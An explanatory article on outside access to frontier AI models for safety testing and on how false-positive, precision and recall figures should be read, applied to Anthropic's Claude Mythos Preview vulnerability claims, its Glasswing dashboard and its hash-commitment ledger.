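# Independent evaluation access to AI models and the reporting of false positives in safety claims

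## Outside testing and the errors a detector makes

Independent evaluation of an AI model is testing by people outside the company that built it. Large developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their new models themselves before release and publish some of the results, usually in a long report called a system card. These reports contain safety claims, which are statements about what a model can do, how it behaves or how well a safeguard works. Developers rely on these claims when deciding whether to release the model.

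Each claim is based on a test, and a test can make two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when the test flags a software flaw, harmful request or dangerous ability that is not there, and a false negative occurs when it misses a real one. Readers cannot judge how reliable the findings are without knowing the errors, and outsiders usually need the developer's permission to count them.

### How testing works and who does it

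*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote when it was still the AI Safety Institute, describes the methods plainly. The cheapest is a large set of questions, on topics such as chemistry or hacking, which the model answers and a second model grades against experts' rubrics. In agent tests, evaluators give the model tools and a task with many steps, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it has to find a hidden item in a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model or get around its safeguards. Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with the model than with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

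AISI's pilot scheme put these methods in tiers. A light, automated round takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If it turns up something worrying or surprising, experts follow up with manual work that can take several weeks.

The developer tests a model first and has the most staff and computing power for testing. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic put its Claude Fable 5 model through internal safety evaluations and red teaming, as well as outside adversarial testing, before release. Outside testers are often private evaluators who work by agreement with the developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this field small and name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, several of which focus on one kind of risk.

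Governments also test models. The US does so through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Its British counterpart, AISI, studied more than 30 leading systems in about two years. Academics, security researchers and customers with no tie to the developer test whatever the public can use.

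Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, because the developer controls where it runs. Anthropic's policy provides for outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible", which leaves both companies wide discretion (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a law in Illinois have begun to require some outside scrutiny, but Apollo Research (2026) still described the access that companies give evaluators before release as voluntary.

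Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get no more access than an ordinary user. The few with early access work under private contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and the developer can influence when the test happens, what it covers and what becomes public. Testing time is also short. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

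Even a government institute can lose access to models before their release. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, which had not happened with an Anthropic model before, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until a US review (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

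Access affects how much weight an outsider's agreement deserves. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low and added that METR's external testing had produced findings "consistent with this assessment". Those findings are real support only if METR had a good chance of catching a problem. Otherwise, METR could have missed one, and Anthropic could have written the same sentence in good faith. For any test, it is therefore useful to know how often it would have caught the problem it was looking for and how often it would have raised a false alarm.

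### Four outcomes, four numbers

A detector here means anything that flags some cases and not others. It could be a language model that searches code for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit), a classifier that screens users' requests, or a blood test. Each case either has what the detector is looking for or doesn't, and the detector either flags it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

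| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Real case | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| No real case | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Four numbers follow from counting the cases in each box:

- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless cases that the detector wrongly flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that are real.
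- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real cases that the detector flags.
- Base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of real cases among everything examined.

Statisticians use "true-positive rate" for recall, but some AI companies' pages use it for precision, and the two can differ enormously. People also confuse the false-positive rate with the share of alarms that are false. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) writes the false-positive rate of an intrusion detector as Pr(A|¬I), the probability of an alarm given no intrusion. Someone who receives an alarm wants to know the probability of an intrusion given the alarm. That probability is the detector's precision, which can be low even when the false-positive rate is also low.

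A detector can catch most vulnerabilities and still produce mostly false reports. Suppose a model reads 10,000 functions, which are small, self-contained blocks of code. Twenty contain a vulnerability and 9,980 are sound. The model catches 18 of the 20, so its recall is 90%. It also wrongly flags 1% of the sound functions, or about 100. In total it flags about 118 functions, so its precision is 18 / 118, or about 15%. An engineer who checks them all will find between five and six false reports for every real one.

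The statement "The model found 18 real vulnerabilities" is still true, but it would be equally true of a far better detector that found the same 18 and raised only one false alarm.

| | Noisy detector | Quiet detector |
|---|---|---|
| Real vulnerabilities found | 18 | 18 |
| Real vulnerabilities missed | 2 | 2 |
| False alarms | about 100 | 1 |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
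| Precision | 15% | 95% |

The sentence would also be true if the code had held 200 vulnerabilities and the model had missed 182 of them. A count of successes gives only the number of true positives, not the number of false positives, false negatives or true negatives. The same limit applies to the figure from Anthropic's Logan Graham, who said that partners using the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found "many thousands of (estimated) high + critical severity vulnerabilities", as quoted in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

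### Why rare cases swamp a good detector

A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate sounds good, so a precision of 15% looks like a mistake in the arithmetic. The cause is the base rate. There are 499 sound functions for every vulnerable one, and 1% of a very large pile is more than 90% of a very small one. Bayes' rule puts the relation in one line:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

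With the numbers above, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.0018. The denominator is 0.0018 + (0.01 × 0.998) = 0.01178, so the fraction is about 0.153.

In a different set of 10,000 functions, 2,000 of them vulnerable, the same detector catches 1,800 of the flaws and raises 80 false alarms, so its precision rises to 96%. A precision figure from a test set packed with known flaws is therefore a poor guide to precision on ordinary software, where flaws are much rarer. To reach 90% precision on the original code, the detector could raise only two false alarms among 9,980 sound functions. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.02%, fifty times lower than its current 1%.

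Stefan Axelsson showed in 2000 that a network intrusion detector needs a very low false-alarm rate to be useful, because almost all traffic is innocent. Erbacher returned to the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) because he thought people in computer security still had no clear idea of what "low" means.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes models trained to recognise malicious commands that misuse programs already present on a computer. The researchers found far more false positives than they had expected and later traced the surplus to the base rate. They warned against making the models too strict, since stricter models also miss more real attacks, and preferred to have human analysts review the extra alarms.

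That is a sensible choice as long as there are enough analysts. An engineer can review 118 reports, but at the same rates, a scan of ten million functions would produce about 118,000, roughly 100,000 of them false.

### Checking only what the detector flagged

In real work nobody knows the truth about all 10,000 functions, although the example has so far assumed that somebody does. Engineers review the detector's candidate findings, meaning things it has flagged that no person has yet checked. They rarely review the 9,882 functions it passed, because that would mean auditing the whole code base by hand, which is the job they wanted the detector to do.

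They can calculate precision from the flagged list alone, as 18 real cases out of 118. If the list is too long to check in full, they can use a random sample of it. Sampling only the most promising entries would overstate precision.

Recall can't be calculated because the real vulnerabilities that the detector missed are all among the items nobody checked. The checkers' notes would be the same whether the detector missed two, which would make recall 90%, or 200, which would make it 8%.

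The false-positive rate can't be calculated exactly either, because its denominator is the number of sound functions, which nobody has counted. It can be approximated if the developer discloses how many functions the model read and if vulnerabilities are rare, since nearly all of the functions are then sound. Without that total, even an approximation is impossible. For example, 100 false alarms would mean a rate of about 1% if the model read 10,000 functions, but about 0.001% if it read ten million.

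Calculating recall and the false-positive rate from the checked cases alone gives meaningless results. All 118 of those cases were flagged, both the real vulnerabilities and the sound functions, so both rates come out at 100%.

Medical statisticians call the problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains it with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which shows whether cancer is present, only to men whose PSA level is above some threshold, so there is little information on how many men below it have cancer. Leaving unverified patients out of the calculation makes sensitivity (recall) look too high and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) look too low, according to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*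 cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals in which 54% had the bias.

The obvious fix is to audit a random sample of the unflagged functions, but this works well only when the detector misses many vulnerabilities. Suppose that two vulnerabilities remain among the 9,882 unflagged functions and an engineer audits 500 of these at random. The audit has about a 90% chance of finding neither. By the usual statistical rule, finding nothing in 500 is still compatible with up to about 0.6% of the unflagged functions being vulnerable, which would mean 59 missed vulnerabilities and a recall of only 23%. The medical simulation study on PSA-type data similarly found that the standard corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives.

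A better way to measure recall is to plant flaws in the code, or use old code whose flaws were discovered later, and count how many the detector catches. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

Short of that, a developer can publish the counts. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review of AI systems that assess lumps in the thyroid gland, recommends that studies report the total number of eligible cases, how doctors verified them and which ones the study excluded. For a vulnerability scan, the equivalent would be the numbers of functions read, flagged and checked, and how the checkers chose which ones to check.

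### Two meanings of "false positive"

"False positive" has two easily confused meanings in writing about AI safety. In the example above, it means a detector's false alarm, as when the model flags a sound function or a safeguard blocks a harmless question. It can also mean an error in evaluating the model itself. In their paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues call it a false positive when evaluators overestimate a model's dangerous capabilities, and a false negative when an evaluation fails to reveal a dangerous capability that exists. This kind of evaluation tests the whole model for an ability such as helping a novice make a pathogen.

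Evaluations can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do. To measure its capabilities, evaluators try different prompts, tools and extra training until they get its best performance. AISI warns that the score comes out too high if they use the same tasks for this tuning and for the final score. Keeping two separate sets of tasks avoids this problem. If evaluators tune too little, the score understates what a determined attacker could get the model to do.

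The two meanings can also overlap. Suppose someone announces the 118 flagged functions from the example as 118 vulnerabilities. The detector's false alarms then exaggerate how dangerous the model is as a hacker. This does not necessarily hurt the company making the claim, because an alarming figure for hacking ability is also an advertisement to customers who want to secure their own code.

A claim that a model can do something needs checking mainly for false positives, and a claim that a model is safe needs checking mainly for false negatives. "We tested for this capability and did not find it" is only as reliable as the test's recall. The result is reassuring if the test would have caught the capability nine times in ten, but it is hardly any evidence of absence if the test would have caught it one time in ten. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluations often have difficulty finding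 any failures, and that the worst behaviour they do find gives only a lower bound on the harm a system could cause. AISI did not think the science was mature enough for an outside test to certify a system as safe.

The two kinds of error also do unequal harm. An overestimate of danger may delay a useful product or leave a chemist without an answer to a legitimate question. Those are real losses, but the people affected will complain, and the developer can correct the mistake. A missed capability goes out with the release and may stay unnoticed until somebody uses it. That makes the cheap first round of testing more important than it looks. In AISI's scheme, a worrying result in that round triggers the expensive expert work, so a false negative in the first few days can mean that nobody runs the test that would have found the problem. AISI listed how often this happens as an open question.

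## Claude Mythos Preview: the vulnerability claims and the error figures published later

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic did not release it to the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services and CrowdStrike, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool.

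Anthropic staff published the technical evidence the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reported "thousands of additional high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities" beyond the few it described. Hardly anyone outside the company could check this claim. More than 99% of the flaws had not been patched, so Anthropic kept the details secret, and only the partners could run the model. Over the next seven months, Anthropic published enough figures for outsiders to work out part of the model's error record.

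### The evidence of April 2026

The researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and told the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. It then either reported that it had found nothing or wrote a bug report with a small demonstration attack. To spread the search, the researchers first had the model rank every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, and then started with the highest-ranked files. At the end, they asked another copy of the model whether each reported bug was real and interesting, which filtered out trivial bugs.

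One example was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The model found it during a set of about a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Another example was a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg that every earlier reviewer and automated test had missed.

Carlini and colleagues offered one statistic for the thousands of flaws they could not describe. Contractors manually reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and rated each flaw's severity. Their ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. The researchers wrote that if this held for the remaining findings, they had over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

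Severity agreement covers only the reports that contractors rated, so it does not show how many they rejected as false alarms. Suppose the contractors open 250 reports, reject 52 as mistaken and rate the other 198. If they match the model's rating on 176 of those, agreement is 89%, while precision, the share of opened reports that were valid, is 79%. If they instead open 1,000 reports and reject 802, with the same 176 matches, agreement is still 89% but precision is 20%. Carlini and colleagues did not report how many reports were rejected, so a reader could not tell these situations apart.

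The researchers had some evidence on false alarms for one class of bug. Most of the flaws they described were memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not touch. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects such errors as they happen, so a model cannot produce the crash for a bug that does not exist. The makers of the Firefox browser had received 112 reports of such bugs from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all 112 were real. In FFmpeg, the researchers had not yet found any false positives with Mythos Preview.

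A crash is good but limited evidence of a flaw. Many serious flaws cause no crash, such as a login check that lets the wrong person in. A crash also doesn't show whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, which is often what the software's maintainers want to know.

### What the critics asked for

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated security tools. In remarks republished by the institute, she added that withholding the model even from a limited independent evaluation kept experts from validating the claims and helped the company's "safety first" image. Ajder, another commentator in the same article, said the claims "appear to be substantial" and did not see them as theatre.

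Khlaaf's complaint about comparisons was fair, because Anthropic had compared Mythos Preview mainly with its own earlier models. On about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, for example, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, compared with roughly 250 to 275 for Opus 4.6. It also took complete control of ten fully patched programs. These results show a large improvement from one Claude model to the next, but not how many of the same flaws a conventional bug-finding tool would have found with the same budget, or how many false reports an engineer would have had to read in either case.

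Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and David Lie made a similar argument ten days after the launch. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, they called the published examples a "highlight reel" and asked for the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. They cited outside tests of similar models, in which a model that caught nearly every real bug also reported plausible flaws in code that was already fixed. Skilled people still need to sort the output of such a model, which makes it less useful to defenders and less dangerous in the hands of amateurs.

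They also worried about who had access. The partners were mostly large vendors of widely used software, the kind of code that language models' training covers best. Training covers medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banking software less well, and Anthropic's engineers also know less about them. An attacker with the right expertise could still use the model on these systems.

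Schneier and Lie proposed three remedies: internationally coordinated independent auditing, mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. None of these requires a general release. Anthropic has since widened access slightly. In October 2026 it expanded a programme that lets vetted security professionals test its strongest models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic does the vetting itself, so the programme still falls short of an independent audit.

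### The case for holding back

Anthropic had a serious reason to restrict the model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by its ability to turn flaws into working attacks, called exploits, and to combine these into complete chains. In a test on known Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which would have contained such an attack. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning.

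The same ability is a reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, because anyone who reads a full report can attack every machine that runs the affected software. The danger continues after a patch comes out. Mythos Preview built some exploits using only a flaw's public identifier and the code change that fixed it, so users who have not installed a patch are exposed as soon as it is public. The software industry usually waits 90 days after reporting a flaw before publishing its details, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

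Both arguments are sound, but neither justifies withholding the number that the critics wanted. Disclosing that contractors had opened 250 reports and rejected 52 would not help an attacker, because those counts don't identify any program or flaw. Anthropic published counts of this kind six weeks later, when nearly all of the flaws were still unpatched.

### The first error figures, May 2026

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reports that the company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Claude Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate findings and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.

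Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 findings. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical severity. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This assumes the 4,450 unchecked findings resemble the checked ones. The security blog flyingpenguin correctly objected that the 90.6% rate describes only the checked findings, not the 23,019.

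There was now a precision figure, and it was fairly high, but the severity ratings were less accurate. Of the 1,587 real flaws, 493 were less serious than the model had rated them. Exact agreement on severity for these findings was therefore at most 69%, far below the 89% from which Carlini and colleagues had extrapolated in April.

Anthropic gave much less information about the partners' own software. Together, the partners had found more than ten thousand high or critical flaws, but Anthropic described no outside check of that total. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare reported 2,000 bugs and a false-positive rate that its team considered better than that of human testers, but Anthropic gave no number for either rate. Mozilla's figure is firmer because Mozilla found and fixed the 271 vulnerabilities it counted in one version of Firefox. AISI had also tested the model, though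 on simulated attacks.

In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found "something fishy about the data" that he could not explain, and complained that Anthropic was asking the public for trust. By then the complaint was only partly fair, because the totals were public. The reports behind them were not, so outsiders could not recount them.

### The dashboard of November 2026

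Along with the May update, Anthropic opened a public dashboard that tracks its findings in open-source software. The next day, a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), recorded the opening total of 1,596 reported vulnerabilities in 281 projects. By 2 November the total had reached 5,087 in 680 projects (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares the November version of the dashboard with the May version, which survives in a copy of Anthropic's original page.

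| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, without it | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |

Anthropic calls the 94.2% a "true positive rate", but it is the number of findings the firms confirmed divided by the number they reviewed, which is precision, not recall. A reader with statistical training could easily take the dashboard to mean that Claude finds 94% of the vulnerabilities in a program, but the share it finds is unknown.

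Testing on old code with known flaws is one way to measure recall, but it is less reliable for a language model, which may have read about those flaws in training. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. For this reason, they preferred to test on undiscovered flaws. This rules out memory as an explanation for a success, but without a list of the flaws in the code, evaluators can't count the misses.

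The dashboard also counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, which is 12% of those reported and under 2% of all candidates. Anthropic considers patches a slower but more reliable measure of impact than its true positive rate. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes, called this "a staggering failure" and doubted the 94.2% figure. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, explained that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while 629 includes every patch that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. KIberblick also pointed out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertised its own products at the end of the post.

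Neither number measures false alarms. A volunteer with forty reports in the queue may leave a real flaw unpatched for months.

### How many of the candidates are real?

The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates, or 17%. They confirmed 6,009 and rejected 367. If they reviewed the other 31,590, the confirmed total would be between 6,009, if they rejected all of them, and 37,599, if they confirmed all of them.

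- If none of the unreviewed candidates is real, the valid share is 6,009 / 37,966 = 15.8%.
- If all of them are real, it is (6,009 + 31,590) / 37,966 = 99.0%.

The published counts alone are therefore consistent with a valid share anywhere from about 16% to 99%, though both extremes are very unlikely. The share would be 57% if half of the unreviewed candidates were real, and 82% if four fifths were. Narrowing the range further requires an assumption about the unreviewed candidates.

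The firms did not draw their 6,376 findings at random, so the 94% valid share may not hold for all candidates. A random sample of that size would have put the share for all candidates very close to 94%, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that they sent the most severe bugs to human reviewers, and the dashboard still describes critical and high-severity findings as the priority.

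The May figures show roughly how strong this selection was. People had checked about 28% of the findings that the model rated severe (high or critical) and about 1% of the rest. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 findings across all severities, and the model had rated about 1,750 of the assessed findings severe. That leaves roughly 150 of the 16,817 candidates in the medium and low groups. The split is approximate because Anthropic assessed a few of the severe findings itself.

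It is unclear whether this raises or lowers the result. The model may be more careful about flaws it considers serious, or it may exaggerate severity when it is wrong, which would concentrate false alarms among the severe findings. The roughly 150 less severe findings did about as well as the others in May, at around 94%, but the sample was small and Anthropic did not explain how the firms picked it. If the firms preferred findings that came with a working crash, which are quicker to confirm, the unreviewed findings would contain a higher share of false alarms than the reviewed ones.

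Reviewing a random sample of 400 unreviewed candidates would resolve most of this uncertainty. The firms reviewed about 4,480 findings in the 164 days between the May and November updates, or 27 a day. At that pace, the sample would take them about two weeks. If 90% of the sample proved real, the margin of error would be three percentage points either way, and the range of 16% to 99% would become narrow enough to be useful.

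### What counts as valid

The 94.2% also depends on what the firms accept as a valid finding. Anthropic's glossary, *About this dashboard* (2026), defines the rate to include duplicates and "won't fix" findings. A duplicate is a real bug that someone had already reported. A "won't fix" bug is also real, but the maintainer is unlikely to repair it, for instance because normal use never reaches the faulty code or because the project does not promise to guard against that kind of attack.

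Anthropic's reason is that the firms judge a finding before the maintainers see it, and only the maintainers can decide whether to fix it. The definition is also reasonable for measuring whether the model hallucinates, since a model that rediscovers a known bug has read the code correctly. But a duplicate takes a maintainer time to read and leads to no new repair. If a firm confirms ten findings, of which three are already known and two are not worth fixing, the dashboard shows ten true positives but the maintainer has only five bugs to fix. Anthropic does not publish how many of the 6,009 fall into either group.

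VulnCheck suspected that duplicates had inflated the rate. Its researcher Patrick Garrity counted two duplicates in the ledger in September and 1,670 in November, and the rate rose from 91.4% to 94.2% over the same period. Most of these duplicates probably never entered the calculation, because they are cases where Anthropic found that two of its own findings were the same bug. On 8 October Anthropic said that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports straight to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. By 2 November the dashboard showed only 3,225 such reports. Anthropic explained in the glossary that it had stopped counting the many reported findings that turned out to be duplicates, along with some that it had withdrawn.

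The drop of around 1,700 is close to the number of new duplicates. About a third of the unverified reports appear to have repeated another of Anthropic's findings. No outside firm had reviewed these reports, so they could not have affected the 94.2%. They are better evidence of the quality of the reports maintainers received.

Removing duplicates and withdrawals leaves 5,276 entries in the ledger. Poireault describes these as validated, but most of the reports among them went out without independent review, so the entries are not a list of confirmed flaws.

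### Reports that nobody checked first

In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors were validating every report before it went out, and promised to announce any change in advance. By 22 May, 1,129 of the 1,596 reports had gone to maintainers without that check. Anthropic said the maintainers had asked for them, and the label on the May dashboard included the words "at their request". By November the label no longer included those words, and Anthropic wrote that it disclosed some vulnerabilities directly and that this "also happens" when maintainers ask. This implies that some unreviewed reports went to people who had not asked for them.

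Direct reports now make up 63% of the total and, according to the dashboard, may contain false positives. Anthropic gives no error rate for them. Their number is likely to grow because in October the company launched OSS Scanner, a free service that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. Anthropic described its own capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck.

The maintainers' experiences differ widely. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 reports on radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs that he maintains almost alone as a hobby. Each came with steps to reproduce the bug and a crash log from AddressSanitizer, and he spotted no false positives. According to VulnCheck, of 34 published reports on curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, the maintainer had rejected 19 and had yet to assess nine. The radare2 reports may be close to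 the best case, because their crash evidence makes mistaken findings easy to rule out.

### Severity again

The November dashboard has a far larger set of severity ratings than the 198 of April. It compares Claude's rating with the outside firm's for 1,868 findings:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
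| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Exact agreement is 88%, almost the same as in April. But Claude and the firms both rated more than half of all the findings "high", and these findings largely determine the average. A maintainer would drop all other work to fix a critical flaw, but the firms confirmed only 170 of the 302 findings (56%) that Claude had rated critical.

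The table also has no column for "not a vulnerability". It covers only findings entered in the ledger, which lists flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. A finding that a firm rejected as false would normally not be entered, so agreement could stay at 88% no matter how many false alarms the firms rejected.

In May, 69% of the real flaws that the model had rated high or critical kept such a rating after review, but in the November table the share is 96% (1,373 of 1,430). The same selection probably explains the increase. Anthropic reports serious flaws first, so a flaw that a firm had downgraded to medium would be less likely to be in the ledger yet.

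Maintainers judge the reports more harshly than the firms do. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic replies on the dashboard that projects have their own severity rules, which Claude does not see when it rates a flaw, and this may well explain the difference. Even so, someone who reads "critical" in one of these reports should expect the project's own rating to be lower fairly often.

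### How the hash ledger works

Anthropic could not publish unpatched flaws but wanted to show that it had them, so it published hash commitments, which are digital fingerprints of hidden documents. In April, Carlini and colleagues listed a few commitments for the flaws they had mentioned without naming. By November, the dashboard's ledger had 7,349 entries. A commitment goes through five steps.

1. Anthropic writes up the finding as a file in a fixed format, with fields for the project, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. A field with nothing to record holds the word "null".
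2. It runs the file through a public function, SHA-3-512, which turns a file of any length into a string of 128 letters and digits called a hash. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash.
3. It publishes the hash with a date and nothing else. Once the maintainer has the report, Anthropic adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
4. When the disclosure window closes, it names the project and the type of bug and publishes the original file.
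5. Anyone can then download the file, run it through SHA-3-512 and compare the result with the hash in the ledger.

Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, so an attacker who reads the ledger learns nothing about the flaw. Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash either, so Anthropic cannot commit to one finding and later reveal a better one in its place.

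A match proves that Anthropic had this exact file when the hash became public, but not that the file describes a real flaw. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this limit in a footnote, noting that the committed files could even be empty.

An entry for OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, shows how little a valid commitment can establish. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-GSDN3H7W · opensc* (2026), the maintainer received the report on 3 March 2026 and the patch came out on 29 March. Anthropic dates the commitment to 9 April, eleven days after the patch. The revealed file describes the flaw in one sentence, which anyone who had read the patch could have written, and its fields for technical details, reproduction steps and demonstration attack all hold "null". Trail of Bits, an outside security firm, judged the finding to be a true positive and the maintainer acknowledged it, which is better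 evidence than the commitment. Even so, Anthropic's report in the entry describes the flaw as found by reading the code and "not yet dynamically reproduced", although the dashboard says that the firms reproduce each issue.

Anthropic notes that the date of a commitment comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider can rely only on the day the hash appeared in public, which for the ledger was 22 May at the earliest.

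The ledger cannot prove that nothing was left out. It had 7,349 entries against 37,966 candidates, so more than 30,000 candidates had no hash. Anthropic adds only findings that it has reported or plans to report, so most of the 367 that the firms rejected would be missing. Every hash in the ledger could be valid whether the model's false-alarm rate was 1% or 80%.

Anthropic never deletes a hash from the ledger, so it cannot quietly drop a finding that turns out badly. By November it had marked 419 entries as withdrawn. Anthropic withdraws an entry if the finding was a false alarm, if the flaw was already known, or if an edit to the file changed its hash, so 419 is not the number of false alarms. When Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, outsiders see only the hash and the date, and cannot tell why it was withdrawn.

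To expose the errors, a ledger would have to include candidates before they were reviewed. Anthropic could record a commitment to each candidate on the day the model produced it and add the reviewer's verdict later, including rejections. An outside auditor could then pick entries at random and ask to see the files in confidence. The public would still have to trust that every candidate had been entered, but that would require much less trust than accepting the quality of 31,590 findings.

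### Late disclosures and shorter deadlines

Commitments help outsiders only if the company eventually opens them, and Anthropic has fallen behind in doing so. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) found in June that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without publication and that 168 more would reach it within a month. On 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it still had not published some high and critical flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier. It gave the maintainers another 30 days and said it would then publish the reports under its updated policy, starting on 1 January 2027.

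From that date, the waiting period for new reports falls to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others. Anthropic argues that flaws no longer stay secret for as long as they did, because when one model can find a bug, another increasingly can too. The company says it is seeing more flaws rediscovered. Its current *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* still allows exceptions, including a 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress on a fix.

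The shorter deadlines should let outsiders inspect many more of the reviewed findings during 2027. The deadlines do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, and the error rate of these unreviewed findings is unknown.

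## Outside checks of AI vulnerability reports: curl, Palo Alto Networks and AISLE

Some organisations with access to Claude Mythos Preview reported what it found in their own code, and other researchers tested cheaper public models on flaws that Anthropic had already revealed. Most of these checks are small, and several come from companies that sell competing products, but they include counts of false alarms, which Anthropic's evidence of April 2026 did not.

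### One scan of curl

curl is a data-transfer tool installed in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos made through the Linux Foundation and signed a contract, but the access never arrived. Instead, someone who did have access scanned curl's source code and sent him the results on 6 May 2026.

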